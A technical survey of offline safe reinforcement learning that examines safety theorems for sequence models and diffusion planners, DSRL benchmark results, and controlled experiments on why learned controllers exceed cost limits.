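| 0.001 | 1 | 120 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 8,080 |
| 0.00001 | 0.05 | 8.8 |

Typical cost limits are 10 to 40. A 200-step episode with a cost of at most 1 per step has a total cost of at most 200, so a bound of 880 rules out no possible outcome. Even with perfect coverage, the bound would be 120. For the bound to fall below 10 with 5% coverage, the system would have to deviate from its usual behaviour less than about once in 88,000 steps.

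Requiring episodes to match both a return and a cost also reduces coverage. If 10% of episodes achieve the requested return, 5% achieve the requested cost, and the two are independent, only 0.5% achieve both. When rewards vary continuously, the chance of matching a target exactly is usually zero, in which case the theorem does not apply.

The theorem describes an ideal Constrained Decision Transformer with unlimited data. It does not cover RCDT, the method Bai and colleagues propose, because RCDT's weights and critics change what the policy learns. They use the theorem to justify adding these parts, since it shows that scarce data on safe, rewarding behaviour is a source of error.

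Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that handles continuous rewards and costs and bounds errors in both directions. They replace exact coverage with a probability density and allow small deviations in reward and cost. They also assume that this density is smooth and that the network can represent the right policy. For a request z = (R, G) and a log of n trajectories, the achieved return and cost are approximately

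$$z+\frac{H^2}{\sqrt n}\,\mathcal F(z),$$

apart from a bias that the assumptions keep small and a remainder that vanishes faster than 1/√n. F is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its average is zero, so this part of the error is as likely to raise the cost as to lower it. For H = 200, the factor H²/√n is 400 with 10,000 trajectories and falls to 1 only with 1.6 billion. The actual error also depends on the size of F.

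This theorem is useful because F is smooth. Requests that are close together have similar errors, so a measurement at one request is informative about its neighbours. The accompanying method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, trains the policy offline and then cautiously adjusts the requested return and cost in live trials. The proof guarantees that, with high probability, every request it tries satisfies the constraint, which is still on expected cost. The live trials mean that the method is no longer purely offline, although they adjust only those two numbers and do not change the network.

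### The safety theorem for Boundary-to-Region

Su and colleagues prove a probability bound and an expected-cost bound for Boundary-to-Region, which trains on trajectories within the limit κ after shifting their cost labels. The theorem supposes that at each step the policy has an implicit prediction ĉ_t of its own cost. The average absolute error of this prediction is at most σ, and a margin δ satisfies

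$$\sigma H<\delta,\qquad \sum_t \hat c_t\le\kappa-\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The second condition places the planned cost below the limit, which is most of what one would want to prove. The printed conclusions are

$$\Pr[C\le\kappa]\ \ge\ 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[C]\ \le\ \kappa-(\delta-\sigma H),$$

where C is the total cost and C_max is the largest cost of a step.

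For an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step and a limit κ of 20, the margin δ can be at most 20, because the appendix also requires every training trajectory to have a total cost of at most κ − δ. With δ = 20 and no deduction for prediction errors, the exponential is e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. The theorem then guarantees only an 18% chance of staying within the limit, even though every training trajectory has a cost of zero at this margin.

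The published proof does not establish that figure. In its favourable case, the planned cost is at most κ − δ/2 and the accumulated error is at most δ, so the total is at most κ + δ/2. With these numbers that bound is 30, but the next line of the proof treats the total as within the limit of 20. The gap between the plan and the limit is only δ/2 = 10, and using 10 instead of 20 in the same formula gives a guarantee of about 5%.

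The expected-cost bound does not follow from the assumptions either. Let κ = 20 and δ = 10, with negligible prediction errors. A policy may plan a cost of 15 and incur 15, which meets both conditions, but the printed bound would put its expected cost at about 10. The assumptions support

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\ \le\ \kappa-\frac{\delta}{2}+\sigma H .$$

This is still enough to meet the limit on average when σH is at most δ/2. The theorem allows σH to be 8 in this example, which would make the bound 23. The appendix also assumes that prediction errors average to zero, which removes σH from the bound, but the result still differs from the printed version.

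A simpler argument gives a better probability. The total cost can exceed κ only if the errors add up to more than δ/2, and their expected sum is at most σH. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, then gives

$$\Pr[C>\kappa]\ \le\ \frac{2\sigma H}{\delta}.$$

With σ = 0.001, H = 1,000 and δ = 20, the chance of staying within the limit is at least 90%. The difficulty is in showing that σ is 0.001. Boundary-to-Region outputs actions and makes no cost predictions to compare with the true costs. In the one-decision example, a model that predicts zero cost for the risky action has an average error of 1, so a small σ rules out the failure that chance produces.

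A second theorem shows that the best trajectory with a cost of at most κ has at least as high a reward as the best trajectory with a cost near κ. This follows because the first set of trajectories contains the second. The theorem describes the training data, and the learned policy may do better or worse than the best trajectory in it.

### Guarantees about a diffusion plan

The theorems for diffusion planners mostly concern the plan. SafeDiffuser (Xiao et al.) proves finite-time diffusion invariance, which means that by some denoising step before the end, every planned state is in the safe region and stays there for the rest of the denoising.

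The barrier condition explains the second half of this result. For a straight wall, it makes the new margin b at least (1 − a) times the old one. With a between 0 and 1, a margin that starts positive can't become negative. A state that starts outside may approach the boundary without reaching it, but aiming for a slightly smaller region solves this. Suppose the wall is at 1, the planner aims for 0.95, a = 0.5, and a state starts at 1.4. The state moves to 1.175, 1.063, 1.006 and then 0.978, so it is inside the wall after four steps.

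The argument is exact for continuous change, but denoising proceeds in discrete steps. Suppose a robot must stay within a circle of radius 1, with b = 1 − x² − y². At the point (0.9, 0), a sideways step of 0.5 satisfies the condition because b does not change to first order in that direction. The new point is 1.03 from the centre, outside the circle. Smaller steps reduce this error. The error does not arise with the elliptical obstacles described earlier, where the curvature adds to the margin.

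In *Constrained Diffusers*, Zhang and colleagues prove that the multiplier method's updates converge to a local optimum of the constrained problem as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity. That problem constrains only the average over the sampled plans, not each plan. The theorem also includes no estimate of the violation that remains when a planner stops after a few dozen or a few hundred steps.

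DiRecT has a more direct guarantee. Giaretta and colleagues prove that the returned plan satisfies the constraint if the optimisation at the last denoising step has a solution, because the algorithm returns that solution. In practice the solver must also find it, and a local solver may fail to do so when there are obstacles. Any planner that ends with a successful projection has the same guarantee, even if it ignores the constraint until then. The proof therefore does not show that DiRecT's earlier corrections help, which has to be tested experimentally.

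TREBI relies on learned estimates instead of a formula for the safe region, so its theory must account for errors in those estimates. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated reward and cost of an episode. A generic calculation shows how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose the planner's prediction of the next state differs from reality by at most ε in total variation, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. After t steps, the difference is at most tε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the error in expected total cost over T steps is at most about εT²/2. For ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this bound is 20, as large as many of the cost limits in use.

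### From a safe plan to a safe run

A plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to an accident. In DiRecT's maze tests, a conventional controller steered a ball along a single plan from start to finish. Giaretta and colleagues note that the ball could stray from a feasible plan because the learned motion did not match the real motion. The ball avoided collisions in 97 of 100 trials in one maze and 94 of 100 in a narrower one, but these figures do not distinguish collisions caused by bad plans from those caused by failure to follow good ones.

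Errors in the motion model build up over the length of a plan. Suppose the model mispredicts the position by 1 cm at each step, and the system's own dynamics enlarge an existing error by 5% per step. After 20 steps the error is

$$0.01\times\frac{1.05^{20}-1}{0.05}\approx 0.33\ \text{m}.$$

A plan that passes an obstacle at a distance of 20 cm may then end in a collision.

Tracking error is the distance between the planned position and the one the robot reaches. If this distance never exceeds d, a plan that keeps at least d away from every obstacle is safe to follow. Control engineers therefore usually tighten the constraint by d before planning. This restores a hard guarantee only if d is a true upper limit on the tracking error, and learning a controller from data does not establish such a limit.

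The barrier condition that *Constrained Diffusers* imposes between successive planned states keeps the planned path safe. To extend this guarantee to the real system, Zhang and colleagues assume that an inverse dynamics model exists and that control inputs are unlimited, but real motors and brakes have limits. For example, a plan that slows a car from 10 to 4 metres per second in a tenth of a second needs a deceleration of 60 m/s², several times what ordinary tyres can provide.

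Replanning corrects small errors, but it can lead to a state from which no safe plan exists. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 45 metres from a wall, can brake at 6 m/s² and plans one second ahead. Continuing at 20 m/s for a second counts as a safe plan because the car would still be 25 metres from the wall, even though it would then need 33 metres to stop. Braking for the next second also counts as safe, since it ends 8 metres from the wall at 14 m/s. In the following second the car covers at least 11 metres even if it keeps braking, so no safe plan remains.

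Every plan that the car carried out was feasible when the planner made it. DiRecT's proposition would hold for each of those plans but would not apply at the last replan, because by then the problem has no solution. The missing property is recursive feasibility, which means that following one feasible plan always leaves another available. One way to ensure it is to require every plan to end in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, such as being parked. FISOR's feasible region has a similar purpose, but FISOR learns that region from data, so errors in it can still leave the system without a feasible plan.

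### What proofs of this kind can establish

The negative results are the most certain, because the one-decision example and the counterexamples of Brandfonbrener and colleagues hold exactly for any amount of data and any size of network. They rule out a general safety guarantee for conditioning on the outcomes of single episodes in systems where chance matters. A designer who wants such a guarantee has to change the labels, estimate average costs or add a separate check.

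A positive theorem is useful only if one can verify its assumptions, which is hard to do from a log. Coverage is the easiest to check, since one can count the episodes that match a request. Near-determinism is harder because it has to hold for every action in every state. For a single state and action, showing with 95% confidence that deviations occur less than once in 100,000 steps takes about 300,000 observations without a deviation, and the log of a continuous system rarely contains the same state twice. Boundary-to-Region does not report its prediction error σ.

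A computer can check whether a plan is feasible before the robot moves. If the solver fails, the system can switch to a fallback such as braking. This is an advantage over a Decision Transformer, which outputs an action without a plan to inspect. Safety still depends on knowing where the obstacles are and on following the plan closely.

No theorem described here certifies a particular trained controller on a real system from the log alone. Testing the controller can support a limited safety claim. If 300 independent episodes pass without a violation, the chance of a violation per episode is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided later episodes resemble the tests. This requires no assumption about coverage or prediction errors, but it requires 300 trials, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

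## Benchmark results on staying within a limit

In simulated tests from 2025 and 2026, the best sequence models kept their average cost within the limit on 85 to 95% of tasks. In one comparison, a method that does not model sequences was just as safe but earned less reward. Nearly all of these scores are averages, so they do not show how often single episodes exceeded the limit. A smaller group of tests measures collisions in each run, with obstacles absent from the training data.

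### The DSRL benchmark

Most of the results come from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 38 tasks and about 75,000 recorded trajectories, in three suites:

- SafetyGymnasium has 21 tasks. In sixteen of them, a simple point robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without entering forbidden areas. In the other five, simulated robots have to run, hop or swim fast without exceeding a speed limit.
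- BulletSafetyGym has eight tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs down a corridor or circles inside a safe zone.
- MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic. Collisions and leaving the road incur a cost.

Liu and colleagues produced the logs much as they had for the Constrained Decision Transformer. They trained online learners under a changing cost limit and thinned the results, but this time they used several algorithms instead of one.

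Liu and colleagues test each method at three cost limits per task, which are 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. They run 20 episodes for each limit and each of three random seeds, or 180 episodes per task. They divide the average cost at each limit by that limit and average the three ratios. A method counts as safe on a task if the result is below 1. On the reward scale, 0 is the lowest total reward recorded for the task and 1 is the highest, so a very poor policy can score below 0.

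### The Constrained Decision Transformer on five tasks and on 38

In its first tests, also in 2023, the Constrained Decision Transformer stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all five robot tasks. Liu and colleagues measured a mean normalised cost of 0.72 and a mean reward of 83.0 on a scale of 100. Plain imitation of the safe trajectories also stayed within the limit on all five, with a cost of 0.39 and a reward of 71.0. The Constrained Decision Transformer earned more reward, but on these tasks discarding the unsafe data was enough to stay within the limit.

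DSRL reported less favourable results. In its main table, the Constrained Decision Transformer had an average cost of 1.01 on 15 of the SafetyGymnasium tasks and 1.08 on 5 of the BulletSafetyGym tasks. Over the full suites, its average cost was 1.06 on SafetyGymnasium, 1.04 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.80 on MetaDrive. The method stayed within the limit on 21 of 38 tasks, while imitation of safe data did so on 31.

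| | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer, cost | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Imitation of safe data, cost | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer, reward | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of safe data, reward | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The two sets of results mostly agree where they overlap. DSRL includes all five original tasks, and the Constrained Decision Transformer again stayed within the limit on each, with costs from 0.65 to 0.98. Its average cost on BulletSafetyGym rose above 1 because of added tasks, especially AntCircle, where its cost was 1.78.

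It did worst on the SafetyGymnasium tasks. It exceeded the limit on all four Button tasks, with costs of about 1.6, and reached 2.53 on CarCircle2. Liu and colleagues say that it performs poorly on complex tasks with a lot of randomness. The theory of conditioning on outcomes predicts this, although the benchmark does not separate randomness from other kinds of difficulty.

The older value-based methods were even less reliable. BCQ-Lag's average cost was 3.29 on SafetyGymnasium, 3.11 on BulletSafetyGym and 2.05 on MetaDrive. CPQ had a cost of 12.51 on CarButton2. Its average cost on MetaDrive was only 0.06, but its average reward there was −0.06, lower than that of the worst recorded drive.

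### Later sequence models

Three later methods did better. Task names in the table give the robot, the activity and, in SafetyGymnasium, a difficulty level. CarCircle1 and CarCircle2 are SafetyGymnasium tasks and differ from CarCircle in BulletSafetyGym.

| Method | Limits | Tasks within the limit | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-to-Region (2025) | three per task | 35 of 38 | CarCircle1, CarCircle2, AntCircle |
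| RCDT (2026) | three per task | 29 of 34 | PointGoal2, CarGoal2, CarCircle1, CarCircle2, AntCircle |
| Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (2026) | 10 for every task | 36 of 38 | PointCircle1, DroneCircle |

Boundary-to-Region and plain imitation of safe data both start by discarding the unsafe trajectories. Boundary-to-Region passed five tasks that plain imitation failed, but it failed AntCircle, which plain imitation narrowly passed. The two methods differ more in reward. Su and colleagues report average rewards for Boundary-to-Region of 0.42 on SafetyGymnasium, 0.62 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.72 on MetaDrive, where plain imitation earned 0.18.

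The comparison between Boundary-to-Region and the Constrained Decision Transformer is not quite even. Su and colleagues trained a separate Boundary-to-Region model for each limit but used one Constrained Decision Transformer for all three. Their main table also uses the DSRL scores for the Constrained Decision Transformer instead of rerunning it.

Bai and colleagues reran the Constrained Decision Transformer with its authors' code and recommended settings. RCDT, like that method, uses one policy for all limits. They tested it with five seeds instead of three. RCDT had a lower cost in every suite, with 0.95 against 1.09 on SafetyGymnasium, 0.68 against 0.77 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.71 against 0.95 on MetaDrive. It also earned more reward in every suite, and the difference was largest on MetaDrive, at 0.69 against 0.40. Their table leaves out the four Button tasks, on which the Constrained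 Decision Transformer had always exceeded the limit in DSRL.

RCDT stays only narrowly within the limit on nine of its 29 safe tasks, with costs between 0.95 and 0.99. On CarGoal1, it passed with a cost of 0.99 while the Constrained Decision Transformer failed with 1.01, a difference too small to mean much. If the limit were 0.95 instead of 1, RCDT would be safe on 20 tasks and Boundary-to-Region on 34.

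Chen and colleagues used a limit of 10 for every task, which is half the strictest DSRL limit in SafetyGymnasium. Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion passed 36 tasks at this limit, compared with 16 for the Constrained Decision Transformer and 15 for TREBI, the earlier diffusion planner. With a pass mark of 0.95, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion would still pass 33. It also stayed within a limit that rose from 1 to 3 to 10 during a single episode.

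Some of Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion's safety comes from doing very little. It earned a reward below 0.1 on eight of its 36 safe tasks, and its reward was negative on two of the Button tasks. On the walking task Walker2dVelocity, it earned a reward of 0.09 with a cost of 0.98, while the Constrained Decision Transformer earned 0.74 with a cost of 0.32. It still had the highest reward of the safe methods compared on 21 tasks, partly because several competitors broke the limit.

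Most of the remaining failures occur in the circle tasks, where reward conflicts with cost because the circle that earns the most reward extends beyond the safe region. Su and colleagues add that the logs contain too few examples of the precise control needed near the region's edge. Episode length may also matter. Liu and colleagues note that the circle tasks in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym are defined almost identically, yet the same algorithms do worse in SafetyGymnasium, where episodes have more and shorter steps.

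The methods also fail on different tasks. Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion stayed within the limit on CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, though with rewards of only 0.14 and 0.33. Its worst result was on DroneCircle, with a cost of 4.56 and a negative reward, while Boundary-to-Region had a cost of 0.34 on that task. None of the three papers tests its method against the other two, so the table does not show which is safest.

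### Comparison with methods that do not plan sequences

The table from Bai and colleagues includes FISOR, which uses diffusion to choose one action at a time, and TraC, which uses no sequence model. TraC sorts the recorded trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones, then trains a policy to imitate the first group and avoid the second.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 34 | Reward, SafetyGymnasium | Reward, BulletSafetyGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
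|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe data | 28 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| FISOR | 28 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| TraC | 30 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 23 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| RCDT | 29 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

TraC passed one more task than RCDT, and plain imitation passed one fewer. Sequence modelling therefore does not explain the safety in this comparison. RCDT does earn more reward at a similar level of safety. It also covers every limit with one policy, whereas Bai and colleagues describe training separate TraC and FISOR models for each limit.

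FISOR was very safe on some tasks and very unsafe on others. Its average cost was 0.03 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.08 on MetaDrive, but between 10 and 18 on the four circle tasks in SafetyGymnasium. Because FISOR aims for no violations at all, costs this high may mean that it learned the wrong feasible region from the circle-task logs.

Su and colleagues compared Boundary-to-Region with LSPC on six BulletSafetyGym tasks. LSPC learns a compressed representation of the recorded actions and restricts the policy to a region of it that reflects both reward and cost. Both methods were safe on all six tasks. Boundary-to-Region had a higher average reward than LSPC (0.63 against 0.57) but also a higher average cost (0.33 against 0.13). Its lead in reward comes entirely from the two tasks with the ball robot, since LSPC's reward was 0.01 higher on each of the other four.

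Planning whole trajectories with diffusion does not guarantee safety either. In the test by Chen and colleagues, TREBI was safe on 15 tasks, compared with 27 for FISOR. Two methods that adapt to new limits without modelling sequences also did better than TREBI. CAPS, which switches between several policies, was safe on 21 tasks, and CCAC, which feeds the limit into its policy and value estimates, was safe on 20. The large difference between TREBI and Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion suggests that how a planner handles the constraint matters more than whether a method uses a planner.

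### Different scores for the same method

Published scores for the same method can differ as much as scores for different methods. The table shows the normalised cost of the Constrained Decision Transformer on the four tasks for which Su and colleagues reported their own run in an appendix.

| Task | Liu and colleagues (DSRL) | Su and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, limit of 10 |
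|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 3.08 |
| CarCircle | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| MetaDrive, medium roads, mean traffic | 0.75 | 1.92 | 0.89 | 2.53 |
| MetaDrive, hard roads, dense traffic | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The stricter limit may explain the cost of 3.08 on AntVelocity. It cannot explain the difference between 0.75 and 1.92 on the medium driving task, because those two tests averaged over the same three limits. That difference could be due to chance, since each task had only three seeds, or to the requested reward, which the tester must choose and which can affect the cost. None of the papers isolates the cause.

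Bai and colleagues found the Constrained Decision Transformer safe on 23 of the 34 tasks in their table, compared with 21 of the same tasks in DSRL. Six tasks were safe in one set of results but not the other. For example, the cost on PointPush2 was 0.65 in DSRL and 1.69 in Bai and colleagues' table, while the cost on BallRun was 1.16 in DSRL and 0.62 in the table.

The clearest conflict is between the results in the method's own paper, by Liu and colleagues, and those of Chen and colleagues. With a limit of 10, Liu and colleagues reported no cost above 0.88 on the original five tasks. With the same limit, Chen and colleagues found costs of 1.60 on AntRun, 1.44 on CarRun and 1.57 on DroneCircle. The different training logs may partly explain the gap.

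Scores for other methods also vary between papers. FISOR's cost on DroneRun is 2.52 in the comparison by Su and colleagues, 0.16 in that by Bai and colleagues and 0.00 in that by Chen and colleagues. TraC's average cost on MetaDrive is 0.05 with a reward of 0.35 according to Su and colleagues, and 0.54 with a reward of 0.53 according to Bai and colleagues.

Some of these discrepancies may be errors of scale. On PointCircle1, Chen and colleagues give FISOR a normalised cost of 15.95 at a limit of 10, or about 160 units of cost per episode. Bai and colleagues give 14.93 as an average over limits of 20, 40 and 80. FISOR has no adjustable limit, so its actual cost should be about the same at all three, and the average ratio would then be

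$$\frac{C}{3}\left(\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{80}\right)\approx\frac{C}{34.3},$$

which puts C at about 510. Bai and colleagues took some baseline scores from earlier papers, and an earlier paper may have divided by a different limit.

A comparison is most informative when one team runs both methods on the same data and at the same limits, as one did for RCDT and the Constrained Decision Transformer. However, researchers usually know their own method better and tune it more carefully.

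### What the averages hide

A method can pass a DSRL task while breaking one of its limits. For example, a policy that ignores its limit and always incurs a cost of 17 would have cost-to-limit ratios of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. These average 0.99, so the task would count as safe. Boundary-to-Region passed the MetaDrive task with easy roads and sparse traffic with an average of 0.70, but it exceeded the limit of 20. Su and colleagues report ratios of 0.26 at a limit of 10, 1.08 at 20 and 0.81 at 40.

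Averaging over episodes also hides how often a policy exceeds the limit and by how much. With a limit of 10, a score of 0.69 could come from a cost of 11 in 63 out of 100 episodes, or from a cost of 345 in two, with zero cost in the rest.

A score of 0.69 at a single limit guarantees only that at most 69% of the test episodes exceeded it. Even a score of 0.00 allows a few violations. Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion scored 0.00 on the HalfCheetah running task, over 60 episodes with a limit of 10. If each violating step counts as 1, two of those episodes could have contained one violation each and the score would still round to zero.

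The main DSRL tables give neither the spread of cost across episodes nor the cost of the worst episode. They therefore show whether a method keeps its expected cost within the limit, but are weak evidence about whether it meets a stricter constraint.

### Obstacles added after training

Giaretta and colleagues counted violations run by run. They trained diffusion planners on ordinary mazes and robot-arm demonstrations, then added obstacles absent from the training data. The planners made a single plan for the ball to follow in the mazes, but replanned during each run in the robot-arm test. Each figure below comes from 100 runs. A run is "safe" if it had no collision or other violation, whether or not it reached the goal.

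| Planner | Broad maze, safe | Broad maze, task score | Narrow maze, safe | Narrow maze, task score | Robot arm, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 0% | 1.60 | 0% | 1.60 | 6% |
| Guidance | 4% | 1.59 | 0% | 1.62 | 88% |
| Projection | 22% | 1.12 | 78% | 0.16 | 77% |
| Constrained Diffusers, augmented Lagrangian | 8% | −0.01 | 0% | 0.16 | 22% |
| SafeDiffuser | 4% | 1.19 | 0% | 0.74 | 37% |
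| DiRecT | 97% | 1.50 | 94% | 1.62 | 100% |

Plain Diffuser, which has no information about the new obstacles, scored well on the task but drove through them every time. Projection was safe in 78% of runs in the narrow maze, but its task score there was about a tenth of DiRecT's, so most of those runs achieved little. Only DiRecT combined a high safety rate with a high task score in both mazes.

Failures also differed in severity. In the narrow maze with projection, the ball spent an average of 37 steps per run inside obstacles. Since only 22 of the 100 runs had a collision, that is about 170 steps per unsafe run, compared with about 4 for DiRecT. With SafeDiffuser, the ball spent an average of 279 steps per run inside obstacles, more than the 104 with no constraint.

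This result does not necessarily contradict SafeDiffuser's proof that every planned state ends up in the safe region, because the proof covers only the plan and the ball may have strayed from it. Giaretta and colleagues also changed the method by adding a fitted model of the ball's motion as a further constraint on the baselines, and a denoising rule designed for obstacles alone may work poorly with it. They tested the basic version of SafeDiffuser, which lacks the two remedies for waypoints that get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. The low scores are therefore better evidence about this adapted version than about SafeDiffuser as originally designed. The same caution applies to Constrained Diffusers.

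The robot-arm results partly support this reading. All the constrained planners except projection did better there than in either maze, and guidance rose from at most 4% in the mazes to 88% on the arm. Replanning may explain part of the improvement, but the arm also had different obstacles to avoid. Safety did not reduce task success, since DiRecT reached the target in all 100 runs, compared with 96 for unconstrained Diffuser.

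If 97 out of 100 runs are safe, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of safe runs is roughly 91 to 99%. Even if all 100 runs are safe, the true violation rate could still be about 3%, which would be far too high for a robot that repeats the task thousands of times a day.

Giaretta and colleagues also planned for 4 to 20 robots at once in four environments, with speed limits and no collisions allowed. DiRecT produced the largest share of safe plans, and its lead was clearest with 20 robots. It also did better than a planner that applied the constraints only at the end, by projecting the finished plans. DiRecT's feasibility proof does not show whether its earlier corrections help, but this comparison suggests that they do.

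One measure in the multi-robot test is generous because each planner generated 128 candidate plans per trial, and the trial counted as a success if at least one was free of collisions. If each candidate had an independent 3% chance of being safe, the planner would succeed in 98% of trials. The measure is fair for a system that knows where the obstacles are and can check its plans before it acts. Giaretta and colleagues also report the share of all candidates that were safe, which matters more for a system that cannot check its plans.

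A final test was to push a T-shaped block to a target under a speed limit. Without the constraint, 65% of the generated trajectories kept to the limit, compared with 100% for both projection and DiRecT. A speed limit is a much easier constraint than an obstacle because the allowed plans form a convex set. DiRecT had a small advantage in task completion, scoring 0.91 to 0.92 against 0.89 to 0.90 for projection. The score with no constraint was 0.93.

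## Controlled experiments on why limits are exceeded

A sequence model can exceed its cost limit because the most rewarding behaviour in its training log is unsafe, because it was trained to match the limit rather than stay within it, or because small errors build up over an episode. In diffusion planners, reward guidance can also push plans over the limit. Benchmark scores do not distinguish these causes, but experiments that change one factor at a time sometimes can. These experiments provide good evidence that unsafe logs, poor conditioning and misleading reward guidance cause violations, and much weaker evidence that accumulated error does.

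### Removing parts of the Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu and colleagues retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer with one part removed at a time and tested each version on their five robot tasks, with a limit of 10, three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. They also tested a plain Decision Transformer with a cost token, which has none of the added parts.

| Version | Mean normalised cost | Mean cost without CarRun | Tasks over the limit | Mean reward |
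|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0 of 5 | 83.0 |
| No entropy term | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1 of 5 | 82.5 |
| No relabelled copies | 1.54 | 1.45 | 5 of 5 | 85.0 |
| Deterministic actions | 4.55 | 1.30 | 4 of 5 | 86.0 |
| Plain Decision Transformer with a cost token | 4.42 | 2.57 | 5 of 5 | 86.4 |

The entropy term made almost no difference. Without the relabelled copies, which teach the model to prioritize low cost over high reward when a request is impossible to meet, the cost was between 1.35 and 1.89 on every task.

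The average for deterministic actions is misleading because most of it comes from CarRun. On that task, the cost was 17.53, or about 175 units per episode, and the reward was 101.5, on a scale where 100 is the best recorded trajectory. The plain Decision Transformer also beat the best recorded reward on CarRun, at a cost of 11.83. Both models therefore drove in a way that no recorded trajectory did, which fits Liu and colleagues' conjecture that a deterministic policy can settle on an unseen action that only looks safe.

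On the other four tasks, the relabelled copies and the random actions lowered the mean cost by similar amounts. It was 2.57 with neither, 1.30 or 1.45 with only one, and 0.79 with both.

The deterministic version probably removes more than the randomness, though. The Gaussian version divides each squared error by a learned variance, so actions that are hard to predict count for less in training. The deterministic version has no variance, so it loses this weighting too. A cleaner test would train the Gaussian version as usual and then always execute its mean action, but the published ablation does not include this test. The result supports the Gaussian output as a whole, but it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the randomness.

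### Changing the log

The reducibility measure, ε, is the best reward among recorded trajectories with costs below the limit minus the best reward among those with costs at or above it. Suppose the limit is 10 and a log contains trajectories with rewards of 70, 60 and 90 and costs of 8, 25 and 30. Then ε = 70 − 90 = −20. Deleting the third trajectory raises ε to 70 − 60 = 10. A learner that ignores cost and copies the most rewarding behaviour will now copy a safe trajectory. The measure gets its name because the constrained problem has been reduced to an unconstrained one.

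Liu and colleagues tested this on two tasks. They deleted the trajectories that exceeded the limit and earned more reward than those at the limit, then trained three methods with no safety mechanism. ε divided by the highest reward in the log rose from −0.040 to 0.189 on AntRun and from −0.281 to 0.102 on DroneRun. The table shows normalised costs.

| Method | AntRun, full log | AntRun, reduced log | DroneRun, full log | DroneRun, reduced log |
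|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The cost fell in all six comparisons. The Decision Transformer's average cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97, although the model still slightly exceeded the limit on DroneRun. Its average reward stayed at 72.6 because a fall from 96 to 81 on AntRun offset a rise from 49 to 64 on DroneRun. Since the methods did not change, the difference must come from the log.

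Liu and colleagues warn against comparing values of ε across tasks, and their own results support the warning. Of their five logs, CarRun's has the ε closest to zero, at −0.005, yet the plain Decision Transformer with a cost token incurred its highest cost there. Chance also distorts ε. A robot that happens to start with a clear path to its goal can earn a high reward at zero cost, and a single such trajectory raises ε and makes the log look easier than it is.

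DSRL includes a broader version of the same test. Liu and colleagues made a "tempting" log by deleting trajectories in the upper half of the reward range and the lower half of the cost range, and a "low-reward" log by deleting those in the upper half of both ranges. The first deletion tends to lower ε and the second to raise it. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, the tempting logs usually led to higher costs and rewards, while the low-reward logs tended to reduce costs.

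The amount of data matters too, but less consistently. When Liu and colleagues removed some of the data from the DSRL logs, most methods had higher constraint costs. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive, while the Constrained Decision Transformer still performed well. Su and colleagues trained Boundary-to-Region on random fractions of the safe trajectories, with a cost limit of 10.

| Task | 5% of safe data | 20% | 50% | 100% |
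|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 2.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DroneCircle | 2.37 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| MetaDrive, easy roads, sparse traffic | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| MetaDrive, medium roads, mean traffic | 0.33 | 2.57 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The BallCircle log has 886 trajectories, so 5% of its safe ones is at most 44. On the two circle tasks, 20% of the safe data was enough for the model to stay within the limit. On the medium driving task, the model was safe with 5% of the data and unsafe with 20%, so the amount of data cannot be the only factor. Which trajectories were sampled may matter as much.

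False labels can also make logged data misleading. For DSRL, Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. CPQ's reward then fell sharply and its cost rose on the SafetyGymnasium tasks.

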